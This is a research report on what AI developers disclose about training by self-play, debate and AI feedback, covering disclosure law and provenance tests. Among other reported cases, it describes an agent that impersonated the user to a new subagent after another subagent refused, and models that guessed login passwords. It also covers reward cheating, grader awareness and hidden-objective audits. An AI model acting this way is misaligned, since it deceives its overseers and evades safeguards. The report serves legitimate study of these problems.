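Anthropic was more specific about its early models. On a 2023 web page about Claude's constitution, Anthropic said it trained Claude with both stages of Constitutional AI, self-critique and then AI feedback, and that the model received no human data on harmlessness. The Constitutional AI paper alone would get a B because it reports research. The web page raises the grade to A because it describes how Anthropic trained Claude.

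In 2024, Anthropic described using a variant of this method to give Claude 3 its character. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, produced several answers to each one and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. People chose the traits, but Claude ranked the answers, so this account is also grade A evidence that Anthropic used AI feedback.

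Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced the earlier list of principles. It applies to mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. In the post introducing it, Anthropic said Claude uses the constitution to write training data, including rankings of possible answers. This suggests that Anthropic still uses AI feedback, but it didn't name a particular model in that statement.

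The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is even less specific. In it, Anthropic says that post-training aimed to make the model's behaviour match the values in the constitution. Several methods could serve that goal. People could write good answers for the model to imitate, the model could revise its own answers, or training could reward answers that a judge model prefers. Anthropic doesn't say in the card which methods it used, so the statement gets no grade.

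Anthropic also discloses that its training data included "synthetic data generated by other models". The phrase could equally describe critiques and revised answers, worked solutions to mathematics problems, or translated documents. According to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's public data summary, the company doesn't list the models it used to generate such data.

The most informative passage is in the card's chapter on alignment, where Anthropic describes searching Mythos 5.1's training episodes for "grader awareness", meaning cases where the model reasons about whatever will score its work. Anthropic explains that the grader may be a language model or something else, such as a fixed rule. This strongly suggests that language models assigned some of the rewards. The evidence falls just short of an A because the definition is general and doesn't identify any task on which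 a language model scored Mythos 5.1's work.

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training episodes in which Mythos 5.1 had cheated and been rewarded for it. In a large group of coding tasks, it found them at a rate of about 0.06%, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Anthropic presents these figures as monitoring, which is easy to mistake for AI feedback. A model's verdict on an episode becomes a training signal only if the developer uses it to change the reward or the data.

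Anthropic disclosed that some of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and that the reward favoured attempts that guessed common ones, such as "admin123". In tests on tasks without this flaw, Mythos 5.1 and every other production Claude model still tried to guess the login details whenever they met a login screen. The company then audited its computer-use environments and temporarily removed about half of them from future training. The card describes specific failures of the reward in unusual detail, but readers still can't tell from it whether a program or a language model gave the reward.

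Commercial secrecy is one likely reason for not disclosing these methods. Before publication, Anthropic asked another Claude model to compare the alignment chapter with internal discussions and look for misleading omissions. The model's instructions included the sentence "We don't want to disclose competitively sensitive information". Training methods probably qualify, though Anthropic does not say what information it meant.

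Outside readers have reached similar conclusions about neighbouring releases. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the training data or methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section for those newer models and earlier versions. The evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on self-critique and AI feedback is therefore strong for 2023 and 2024 but much weaker for the models it released in 2026. Anthropic may have stopped using self-critique, or it may only have stopped describing it.

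### Research at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind gets a B because it concerns an experimental model rather than a released version of Gemini. Outsiders would learn far more from a statement by Google about how it trains Gemini on tasks without an answer key than from another mathematics result.

Microsoft's B comes from a paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, who trained an attacker model and a defender model together using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt. Earlier projects had used self-play with PPO, which usually relies on a value model, or had trained on pairs of better and worse outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that training the two models together is difficult because each has to improve in several ways at once. GPT-Red uses the same general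 approach, but Microsoft has not linked the paper to a product the way OpenAI linked GPT-Red to GPT-5.6.

Microsoft AI names a specific model, MAI-Thinking-1, and describes much of its training. The company trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and then combined their abilities in a single model. It also used self-distillation, in which a model learns from outputs that it or a closely related model produced. Neither technique is self-play in itself, because specialists can learn without competing and a model can imitate its own best answers without an opponent or a critic.

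Microsoft AI emphasises that it did not distil other companies' models, and it kept model-written text out of pretraining. Those choices limit whose outputs MAI-Thinking-1 imitated, but Microsoft could still have used one of its own models as a judge to provide AI feedback. The company also says that the model learned from "human preference and safety signals", which doesn't rule that out.

### Several agents, one trained model

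OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computing at answer time. Parallel attempts need not involve discussion between agents. The system could, for example, generate ten answers separately and return the best one. The table therefore gives the model a C at most.

Anthropic provides clearer evidence for a C. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests in which several agents share a task, and Anthropic describes agents instructing one another during internal use. In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review, and Fable 5.1 passed the job to a subagent. The subagent refused because a message from another agent did not count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote to it as if the user were writing, but a safety check blocked the command. This is good evidence that Claude agents interact, and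 sometimes disagree, while they work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic trained them together or rewarded one for correcting another.

Anthropic's test results raise a similar problem, because they can't show whether it trained Claude on the attacks used in the tests. The security company Gray Swan trained an attacker called Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios for which Anthropic reports results. With Anthropic's additional safeguards switched off, a stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. All the successes came when a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic presents this as a stress test. If it also trained Claude on Shade's attacks, the method would resemble OpenAI's.

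### Where the record is strong, thin or empty

The record is strongest for training against model-written attacks, because OpenAI has named the models, described the attacker's rewards and repeated the claim in a later system card. But the self-play took place in the attacker's training, and it is uncertain how much it affected the released models.

The evidence that developers use AI feedback is strong for Olmo 3 and the early Claude models but thin for current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence for self-critique is similarly uneven, and the only A grade is three years old. CriticGPT shows that OpenAI has experimented with a trained critic, but not that critiques have since become a regular part of training.

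None of the statements in the table attributes a released model's abilities to debate or to learning from board games, word games or problems the model sets itself, although there is plenty of research on all of these methods. The methods may not yet be worth using at large scale, or the companies that use them may see no advantage in saying so. OpenAI's delay in disclosing its attackers shows that the second explanation is realistic.

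### Developers that release weights

Olmo 3 is the most clearly documented model in the table, because Ettinger and colleagues name the scorer for each kind of task. For Claude or GPT, readers often have to work out the source of the reward from a definition, a footnote to a test or a post published months later.

A model's released weights do not show which judges scored its answers during training. Olmo 3 is informative because the institute documented its training and published the supporting material. A company could keep its weights private and still name the scorer for each stage of training. Microsoft AI's long account of reinforcement learning shows that a large company can publish much more about its methods than a system card usually contains.

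The table probably understates what developers of open-weight models have disclosed, because it leaves out the Chinese companies. Moonshot AI has described using a self-critique method based on written criteria in training Kimi K2, and DeepSeek has described a trained verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. Both are open-weight models. Both companies identified the model and the specific method, as grade A requires. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic seldom provide this kind of evidence outside the sections on security.

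## What must developers disclose about how they train?

No law in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires a developer to tell the public that it trained a model by self-play or debate. EU law requires developers to describe their training methods in documents that regulators can request. Developers can publish more than the law requires, but most large ones publish little.

### What developers volunteer

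The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on whether they make 100 pieces of information public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 41 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. This December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

The drop in the average score overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only five or six points, although seven of the nine scored lower. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

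Several indicators concern training methods or model-generated data. The published scores show that at least five companies failed both indicators on synthetic data.

| Information made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Every stage of training | About half |
| The aim of each stage | About half |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
| Other models it derives from, such as a teacher | 7 |
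| Abilities targeted in post-training | 7 |
| Safety measures added in post-training | 8 |
| Main sources of synthetic data | At most 8 |
| Purpose of that synthetic data | At most 8 |

No indicator directly covers the source of the reward in reinforcement learning. Under the scoring guidance in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a developer can describe a training stage's aim by stating its general purpose, such as making the model less harmful. A developer could therefore earn that point by writing that reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning, without mentioning that a debate judge supplied the reward.

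The scorers are stricter about whether the list of stages is complete. Anthropic named human feedback, Constitutional AI and character training as techniques it used for Claude 4, but scored zero because the scorers could not identify the separate stages or tell whether Anthropic's older descriptions still applied.

The synthetic-data indicators would reveal more about self-play. To earn both points, a developer must name the models that generated its five largest sources of synthetic data and explain what the data was for. A model that wrote many of its own training problems would probably be among those named. Anthropic scored zero on both indicators, as did OpenAI in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Google says in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that it acquires data using "most of these industry methods", but it doesn't specify which.

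### The EU's documentation duty

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write technical documentation, including a description of the training process. They must provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give some information to companies that build products on the models, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

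These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Mishcon de Reya, *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, 2025). The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for older models in August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

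Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Wan and colleagues counted seven of the 13 companies in their study as full signatories in late 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, but the Act still applies to any models they offer in the EU. Some free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, but not those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

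The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025), one part of the Code, comes with a *Model Documentation Form* for the required information. The table lists the items in the form that are most relevant to self-play, debate and critique.

| Item | Recommended length | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stages and techniques, and what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | On request | No |
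| How and why the developer made its main training choices | 200 words | On request | No |
| How it obtained data, including the models and methods that generated synthetic data | 300 words | On request | No |
| Whether the data includes synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Tick box | On request | Yes |
| How it processed the data | 300 words | On request | Yes |

The form has no column for the public. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require them to. When the AI Office requests an item, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and it can ask only for what it strictly needs for its work at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and both must protect trade secrets.

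A developer that trained a model by debate should describe this under training techniques, but the description could be very vague. For example, "reinforcement learning on synthetic reasoning problems used automated graders" would be true of both a debate with a model as judge and ordinary RLAIF. The form's own example is no more detailed, covering post-training in a single sentence about a dataset of human preferences.

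Regulators should receive more information about the largest models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires, where applicable, a detailed description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. Developers that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter also agree to send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally before release. The report includes a high-level account of the training method, so the AI Office doesn't have to request it.

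### The EU's public summary

The public summary covers the content a developer used for training, including post-training. In the synthetic data section of the Commission's template, the developer states whether it created such data and identifies the models that generated it. This could reveal that a model learned partly from its own output, but not whether that output consisted of debates, critiques, invented problems or translations.

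Much of the template calls for very broad answers. For example, the options for the amount of audio in Google (2026), a summary that covers Gemini 3 Pro, are less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours.

The template also fits reinforcement learning poorly. Suppose a model writes an argument, a judge model gives it a reward of 0.75, and training makes similar arguments more likely. The text of the argument is arguably synthetic training content, but the reward has no obvious place in the summary. The developer could list the model that wrote the argument and leave out the judge, even though the judge determined what the other model learned.

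### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report with information including the model's intended uses, supported languages and risk assessments.

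SB 53 does not require either document to explain the training method in general, but the computing used for reinforcement learning counts towards the law's 10^26 threshold. A long debate run could therefore bring a developer under the law, and the developer still would not have to tell the public that it used debate.

If the developer relied on debate training to prevent a catastrophe, it would have more reason to describe the method, because its framework has to cover how it reduces such risks. It could still withhold trade secrets if it described what kind of information it had removed and why. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Falsely claiming that a model had learned from human feedback would not necessarily break this rule, because the claim might not concern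 catastrophic risk.

AB 2013, another California law, took effect on the same day and covers generative AI systems made available to Californians, with a few exceptions. Developers must publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including those for fine-tuning. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining its purpose is optional.

AB 2013's definition of synthetic data generation may leave out some self-play. It covers processes that use "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. SPADE might meet this definition because it gives its task-setter documents to work from. Absolute Zero is a less clear case because its task-setter works from problems the model wrote earlier. A developer could argue that these are not seed data, or that problems written during training and then discarded never formed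 a dataset. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, focuses on risks and safeguards and does not require a general account of training methods. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

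The federal government opposes both states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order did not itself repeal any of them.

### One model under all these laws

Suppose a large American company releases a model in the EU, California and New York. During post-training, the model wrote two million problems. Two copies of it then debated the answers, and an older, unreleased model chose the winners. The company has signed the whole EU Code, and its model is large enough for every law described here to apply.

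| Text | What the public would learn | What authorities would learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Nothing | The training techniques and how the company generated the problems, on request |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Possibly a summary of the risk report | A high-level account of the training method, without a request |
| EU public summary | That the company used synthetic data from its own model | The same |
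| California SB 53 | Debate, if the company presents it as a safeguard against catastrophic risk | Serious incidents and catastrophic risks from internal use |
| California AB 2013 | Probably that the company used synthetic data | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as under SB 53 | Serious incidents |

A careful reader of the public documents could learn that the model trained on synthetic text from one of the company's own models, but not whether that text came from debates or from rewriting encyclopedia articles. Only the documents for EU regulators should mention debate, and even there the company might refer only to "automated graders".

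None of these texts explicitly requires the company to keep the two million problems, the arguments or the individual verdicts. The company also doesn't have to measure how often the judge was wrong, although the success of debate training depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Its model could learn to fool the judge, as the policy did in DeepMind's RLAIF runs, and the company could still describe its training method truthfully to the AI Office.

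### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's most common reason for withholding information is competition. It says the information is proprietary for 27 of the Index's indicators, including those on synthetic data. This argument is serious for details such as the word limits that stabilised DeepMind's debates. A company that discovered such a limit privately might have used a lot of computing power on failed runs, which competitors could avoid if the limit were published. xAI made a related argument in December 2025, when it sued to block AB 2013 on the grounds that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

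Google gave Wan and colleagues more specific reasons. It said that details of training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material where the developer will collect it. It also argued that competitors or attackers could combine figures on computing, model size and architecture to work out more than they could from any one figure. The poisoning argument is weaker for problems that a model writes itself, because outsiders can't plant those on a website, though they could still tamper with documents that the model uses for ideas.

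Publishing the details of a judge could also help people misuse a model. Someone who knew which model had judged the training debates could look for arguments that fool that judge, then try them on the released model. The risk is greater if the judge is publicly available, since an attacker could test thousands of arguments on it. This is a reason to withhold the judge's name or prompt, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that the judge was a language model.

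Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason not to discuss their data. In its answer on licensed data, Anthropic says that naming the sources wouldn't necessarily make development more responsible. The same objection could apply to training methods, since a company can accurately describe how it uses debate and still use it badly.

### The case for disclosure

Wan and colleagues argue that information about training data helps researchers to reproduce results and interpret a model's test scores. The second benefit is especially important for methods in which one model judges another. The Llama policy that learned to praise its own refusals, for example, got a high creative-writing score from a benchmark judge. OpenAI had made both that judge and the one used in training, so anyone who knew about the training judge would have had good reason to distrust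 the score.

Disclosure also makes companies more accountable for their claims. If a company says that debate made its model more honest, researchers can compare that claim with published experiments only if they know roughly who judged the debates and on what tasks. Business customers also have an interest in disclosure, because they take on some of the risk when they build products on a model. Wan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the high scores of companies that sell mainly to businesses.

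They also point out that companies in similar positions disclose very different amounts, which suggests that secrecy is partly a choice. IBM earned every point for data, computing and training methods. But this is only weak evidence that leading developers could disclose as much with little harm to their business. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and a competitor would presumably gain much less from copying it than from copying the best model on the market.

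Anthropic and Google describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, even though they cite security or competition when withholding other information. A company can therefore explain a sensitive practice in general terms without revealing the details.

The same approach could work for training. A developer could state, for each broad kind of task, whether the reward came from people, a program, a language model or a debate, as the Olmo 3 report does. It could also state whether the model wrote its own problems. Competitors would learn little from this list, because the methods are already published, and the developer could keep its prompts, word limits and reward formulas private. The list would still answer the basic question that the EU's public summary and California's laws leave open.

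As a compromise, the EU gives regulators more detail than the public, in confidence. This protects trade secrets and lets officials demand information that a company would not publish. But it helps outside researchers only if regulators act on what they learn, and for many models the AI Office will see a description of the training method only if it requests one.

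## What can a finished model reveal about how it was trained?

An outsider can often work out which base model a finished model came from, and sometimes which other model's answers it imitated. But researchers do not appear to have a test that shows whether a model learned by self-play, debate or critique, mainly because different kinds of training can produce the same behaviour.

Three models trained in different ways could give identical replies to the counting question from the first section, each solving it and warning against subtracting the multiples of 10 twice. One might have learned from a debate judge's verdicts, another from a program that checked final answers, and the third by imitating the debate-trained model's solutions. Debate also leaves little to examine, because users see the generator's answers but not the critic's turns from training. If both roles shared one set of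 weights, an outsider can ask the released model for a critique, but getting one is little evidence of debate training, since almost any capable model will write one.

Researchers can reach most commercial models only through an interface that returns text and sometimes token probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can also measure its internal activity and compare its weights with those of other models.

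### How much a telltale trait is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of debate-trained models and 40% of other models readily concede a mistake when a user points it out. Before testing a new model, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that it was debate-trained. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be debate-trained, and 12 of those would readily concede mistakes. Of the other 80, 32 would too. Seeing the model readily concede a mistake therefore raises the probability that it was debate-trained from 20% to only about 27% (12 in 44).

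More traits would help if they were independent. Five independent traits with the same rates would raise the probability to about 65%. But a model that readily concedes mistakes probably also apologises for them, so counting both traits would count much of the same evidence twice. The investigator also needs to know how common each trait is, which is hard to estimate when so few models have documented debate training.

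### Recognising a model's style

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It matched new responses to the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy barely fell when they shuffled the words in each response, so much of the signal is in word choice. But the classifier had to pick one of the five models, so the 97.1% figure doesn't show how often it would wrongly attribute text from a sixth.

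Related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier's accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. But it distinguished a Qwen model's text before and after post-training with 96.8% accuracy. Post-training clearly changes a model's text, though the experiment doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Someone could train a similar classifier on text from debate-trained models and others, but if all the debate-trained examples came from one company, it might learn to recognise that company's style instead.

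### Descent and imitation

Tests of whether one model descends from another are much more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs similar hidden units from two models and checks whether their positions match. Hidden units are the internal components of a network that each compute one number. They have no natural order, so if the two models started from separate random weights, similar units should not tend to occupy the same positions. Fine-tuning mostly leaves the units where they were, so the positions in a fine-tuned model should still mostly match those in the original.

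The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 open models. It gives an exact p-value, the probability of seeing a match at least this strong if the models were unrelated, so an investigator can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. The p-value is exact only under some assumptions about training, and someone could defeat the test by reordering a model's units. Zhu and colleagues offer another test that withstands reordering but gives no exact p-value.

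*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model was derived from another. The test doesn't require the weights of the suspected derivative. Language models memorize text from late in training better than earlier text. If a developer shuffled its training data, only a model derived from the developer's should assign systematically higher probability to the later text. The paper tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. Only someone who knows the original training order can run this test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler test, which checks whether two models choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do.

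If a company says it used debate to train a particular open model, these tests can confirm that it started from that model, but not how it trained the model afterwards. Zhu and colleagues also count two models as independent if one was trained only on the other's outputs. Detecting this kind of training, called distillation, requires a different test.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. For each candidate teacher's answer y to a prompt x, they calculate

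log p_suspect(y|x) − log p_earlier(y|x),

averaged over the answer's tokens. The teacher whose answers have become most probable, relative to the earlier checkpoint, is the likely source. In controlled experiments, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 models. Using the suspect's probabilities alone, it was right for at most 29% of any teacher's students.

An outsider may not have the right checkpoint. SCOUT, a method Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) present in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, avoids this problem by comparing sentence structure, using sequences of three to five parts of speech. They tested it on 12 public models descended from ones that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, and it identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 on each of four sets of prompts. It also correctly found that two base models had not learned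 from R1, but two models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

Ten of the 12 models were first trained to imitate R1, then went through reward-based or self-play training that used no more of its answers. Traces of imitation can therefore survive later RL, but SCOUT does not identify that later training. Jang and colleagues also caution that a model may have had a teacher even when SCOUT finds none.

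Pooling evidence from many answers can make imitation easier to detect. *Poster* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a signal barely distinguished distilled models from independent ones on single answers, but separated them perfectly when pooled over a set of answers. A teacher model's owner can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the model's outputs in advance. *Watermark Basins* (2026) found that the rate of false accusations was then about the rate expected from the chosen threshold.

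All these distillation tests look for a teacher model whose text the tested model learned to imitate. They would probably miss a model that served as a judge, because its verdicts affect which answers the tested model favours but give it no text to imitate. In self-play, the model writes its own training text, so there may be no outside teacher to find.

### Exposure to particular problems

Fine-tuning on a written answer makes the model more likely to produce it, and an investigator who has that answer can check for this. In RL, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, which outsiders have usually never seen. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared the two methods by including 64 known problems among 640 RL prompts. Imitating answers to the known problems left a much stronger trace than RL did. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025)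 found that how a model behaves on a prompt is a better sign that it was trained on that prompt than how well it fits a fixed answer.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, have a model solve a problem and then ask it for a different solution. They measure how uncertain the model is about each token, and take similar patterns of uncertainty in the two solutions as a sign that RL has fixed the model on one line of reasoning. They call the test Self-Critique, but the name does not refer to critique as a training signal.

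*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how a model's internal activity changes when key information is removed from a problem, and compares this with the change for similar problems. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tested 13 older methods, including Self-Critique, under more realistic conditions. The tests used a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model post-trained on more than 2.5 million examples, with others set aside at random for comparison.

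The table gives each test's AUC, the probability that it scores a random training problem above a random other problem. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Test | Model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL | 0.70 |
| Self-Critique | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct after RL | 0.64 |
| LaRA | LIMR after RL | 0.80 |
| LaRA | Eurus after RL | 0.63 |
| LaRA | Olmo 3.1 after RL | 0.54 |
| Min-K%++, based on a text's least likely tokens | WildTrace's Olmo 3 after fine-tuning | 0.66 |
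| Min-K%++ | WildTrace's Olmo 3 after RL | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | WildTrace's Olmo 3 after RL | 0.49 |

When Gwak and colleagues set LaRA to wrongly flag 5% of the problems a model hadn't trained on, it identified 46% of LIMR's training problems, 19% of Eurus's and 4% of Olmo's. Even the best figure is uncertain, because they tested only 30 problems of each kind per model. The problems not used in training all came from a 2026 competition, so LaRA might partly have been detecting the difference in source. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by drawing both groups from the same data, so their near-chance results after RL are more convincing.

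Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a model had trained on a problem, not whether the reward came from a program, a judge or an opponent. Self-Critique worked about equally well after three different RL algorithms (AUCs of 0.60 to 0.61), so a positive result wouldn't identify the algorithm either. And if a model invented its own problems, an outsider wouldn't have those problems to test with.

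### Comparing weights in matched models

The best way to find a sign of debate training would be to compare models that differ only in how they were trained. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of other training methods in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on the same mathematics solutions, using different training objectives. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weight changes, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

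Imitating every solution, imitating only the correct ones, and weighting solutions by reward produced almost the same change, with similarities of about 0.97. Someone with the weights from before and after training would have struggled to tell whether training had used a reward.

The change produced by the RL algorithm GRPO, for which the model wrote its own solutions, had a similarity of only 0.025 to the change from imitation. But a low similarity doesn't show that two models learned by different methods. Two imitation runs that differed only in their random seeds had similarities of just 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, and GRPO and DAPO, a closely related algorithm, had a similarity of −0.16.

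Nikolich and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, mostly on mathematics. Other comparisons may reveal more about the subject of training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Julian Minder and colleagues used an AI agent to compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But knowing that a model was trained on chemistry doesn't reveal who or what judged its answers.

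To look for signs of debate training, researchers could train copies of one model with a judge alone, with a judge and a critic, and with a program that checks answers, using several random seeds for each. They could look for a trait that distinguishes debate-trained models in some of the runs, then test it on the remaining runs and on models from other developers. If 90% of debate-trained models and 5% of the others had the trait (these numbers are invented), finding it in a model would raise the probability that the model was trained with debate from 20% to about 82%.

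### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes a trace of RL in the written reasoning of its o3 model. During part of o3's RL training, before any safety training, researchers gave it tests of whether it would misbehave. The share of samples in which it reasoned that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about rewards, hidden checks and graders, even on a test where its reasoning stayed about the same length. More recent RL runs at OpenAI showed a similar increase.

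Thinking about the grader can help a model earn reward whether the grader is a program, a reward model or a debate judge. Such thinking in a finished model therefore suggests that it was trained with RL, but doesn't identify which RL method was used.

OpenAI could see the increase because it had checkpoints from training. The evidence from the finished model was less consistent. On a test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in this RL stage to 2.7% at release. On another test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the fall means the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

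### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden objective or behaviour into a model and test whether others can find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

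AuditBench repeats this kind of exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models and an AI agent as the auditor. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and most do not readily disclose it. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded only 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and had received the stronger form of training against confession. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in an ordinary model.

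These audits look for unusual behaviour, which a debate-trained model may not have, but one technique could provide a clue about training. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the auditor had these models write the user's next message, the simulated user often claimed to work at Anthropic, which reflected the training data. An outsider could similarly check whether a released model tends to continue a bare transcript with a critic's objections and a judge's verdict. This would be weak evidence, because its pretraining data might have included text about debates.

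### Asking the model

A model's account of its training is weak evidence because training changes its weights without necessarily giving it a memory of the process. In debate training, for example, the reward is a number the algorithm uses to update the model, and it need not appear in any text the model reads. When a model describes its training, it may be drawing on articles about similar models or on answers its developer wrote for it. A model trained to imitate Claude might describe Claude's training as its own.

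Models can sometimes report traits they acquired in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often disclosed the planted behaviour when asked, until they were trained further not to. But when the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have. With this tool, the auditing agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone. A model's answer is therefore most useful when it includes something an investigator can check elsewhere, such as the name of a dataset.

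### Repeating a published recipe

Researchers who repeat a published recipe and get a similar result have shown that the method can work, but not that a company used it. For example, Absolute Zero and ordinary post-training brought the same Qwen model to almost the same average score, so we can't conclude from the score that the model's developer used Absolute Zero.

A failed attempt is hard to interpret too, because the company might have relied on an unpublished detail, such as a word limit for the critic. Even when a developer has declared its whole procedure, we can't confirm from the finished model that the developer followed every step. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a contractor could skip some of the agreed training and still deliver a model with plausible test scores. Records made during the training run would provide more direct evidence.

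## Can a developer prove how a training run was carried out?

A developer can already prove parts of a training run, but probably not yet that it trained a model by debate. Researchers have built a system that records every update to a model with 2 billion weights and repeats about 1% of those updates, which adds at most a fifth to the training time. They tested it on ordinary text prediction, with data prepared in advance. In debate and self-play, the model writes its own data during the run, and researchers do not appear to have a working system that covers this.

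### What the record must contain

Suppose a developer says that it trained a released model by debate, and one of the debates was about the counting question from the first section. To support the claim, the record of that debate would need to include:

- the prompts that gave each copy of the model its role, and the checkpoint that wrote each turn
- everything both copies wrote, such as the solution ending in 31 and the critique pointing out the double subtraction
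- the judge's exact version, its prompt and its eight votes, say two for the generator and six for the critic
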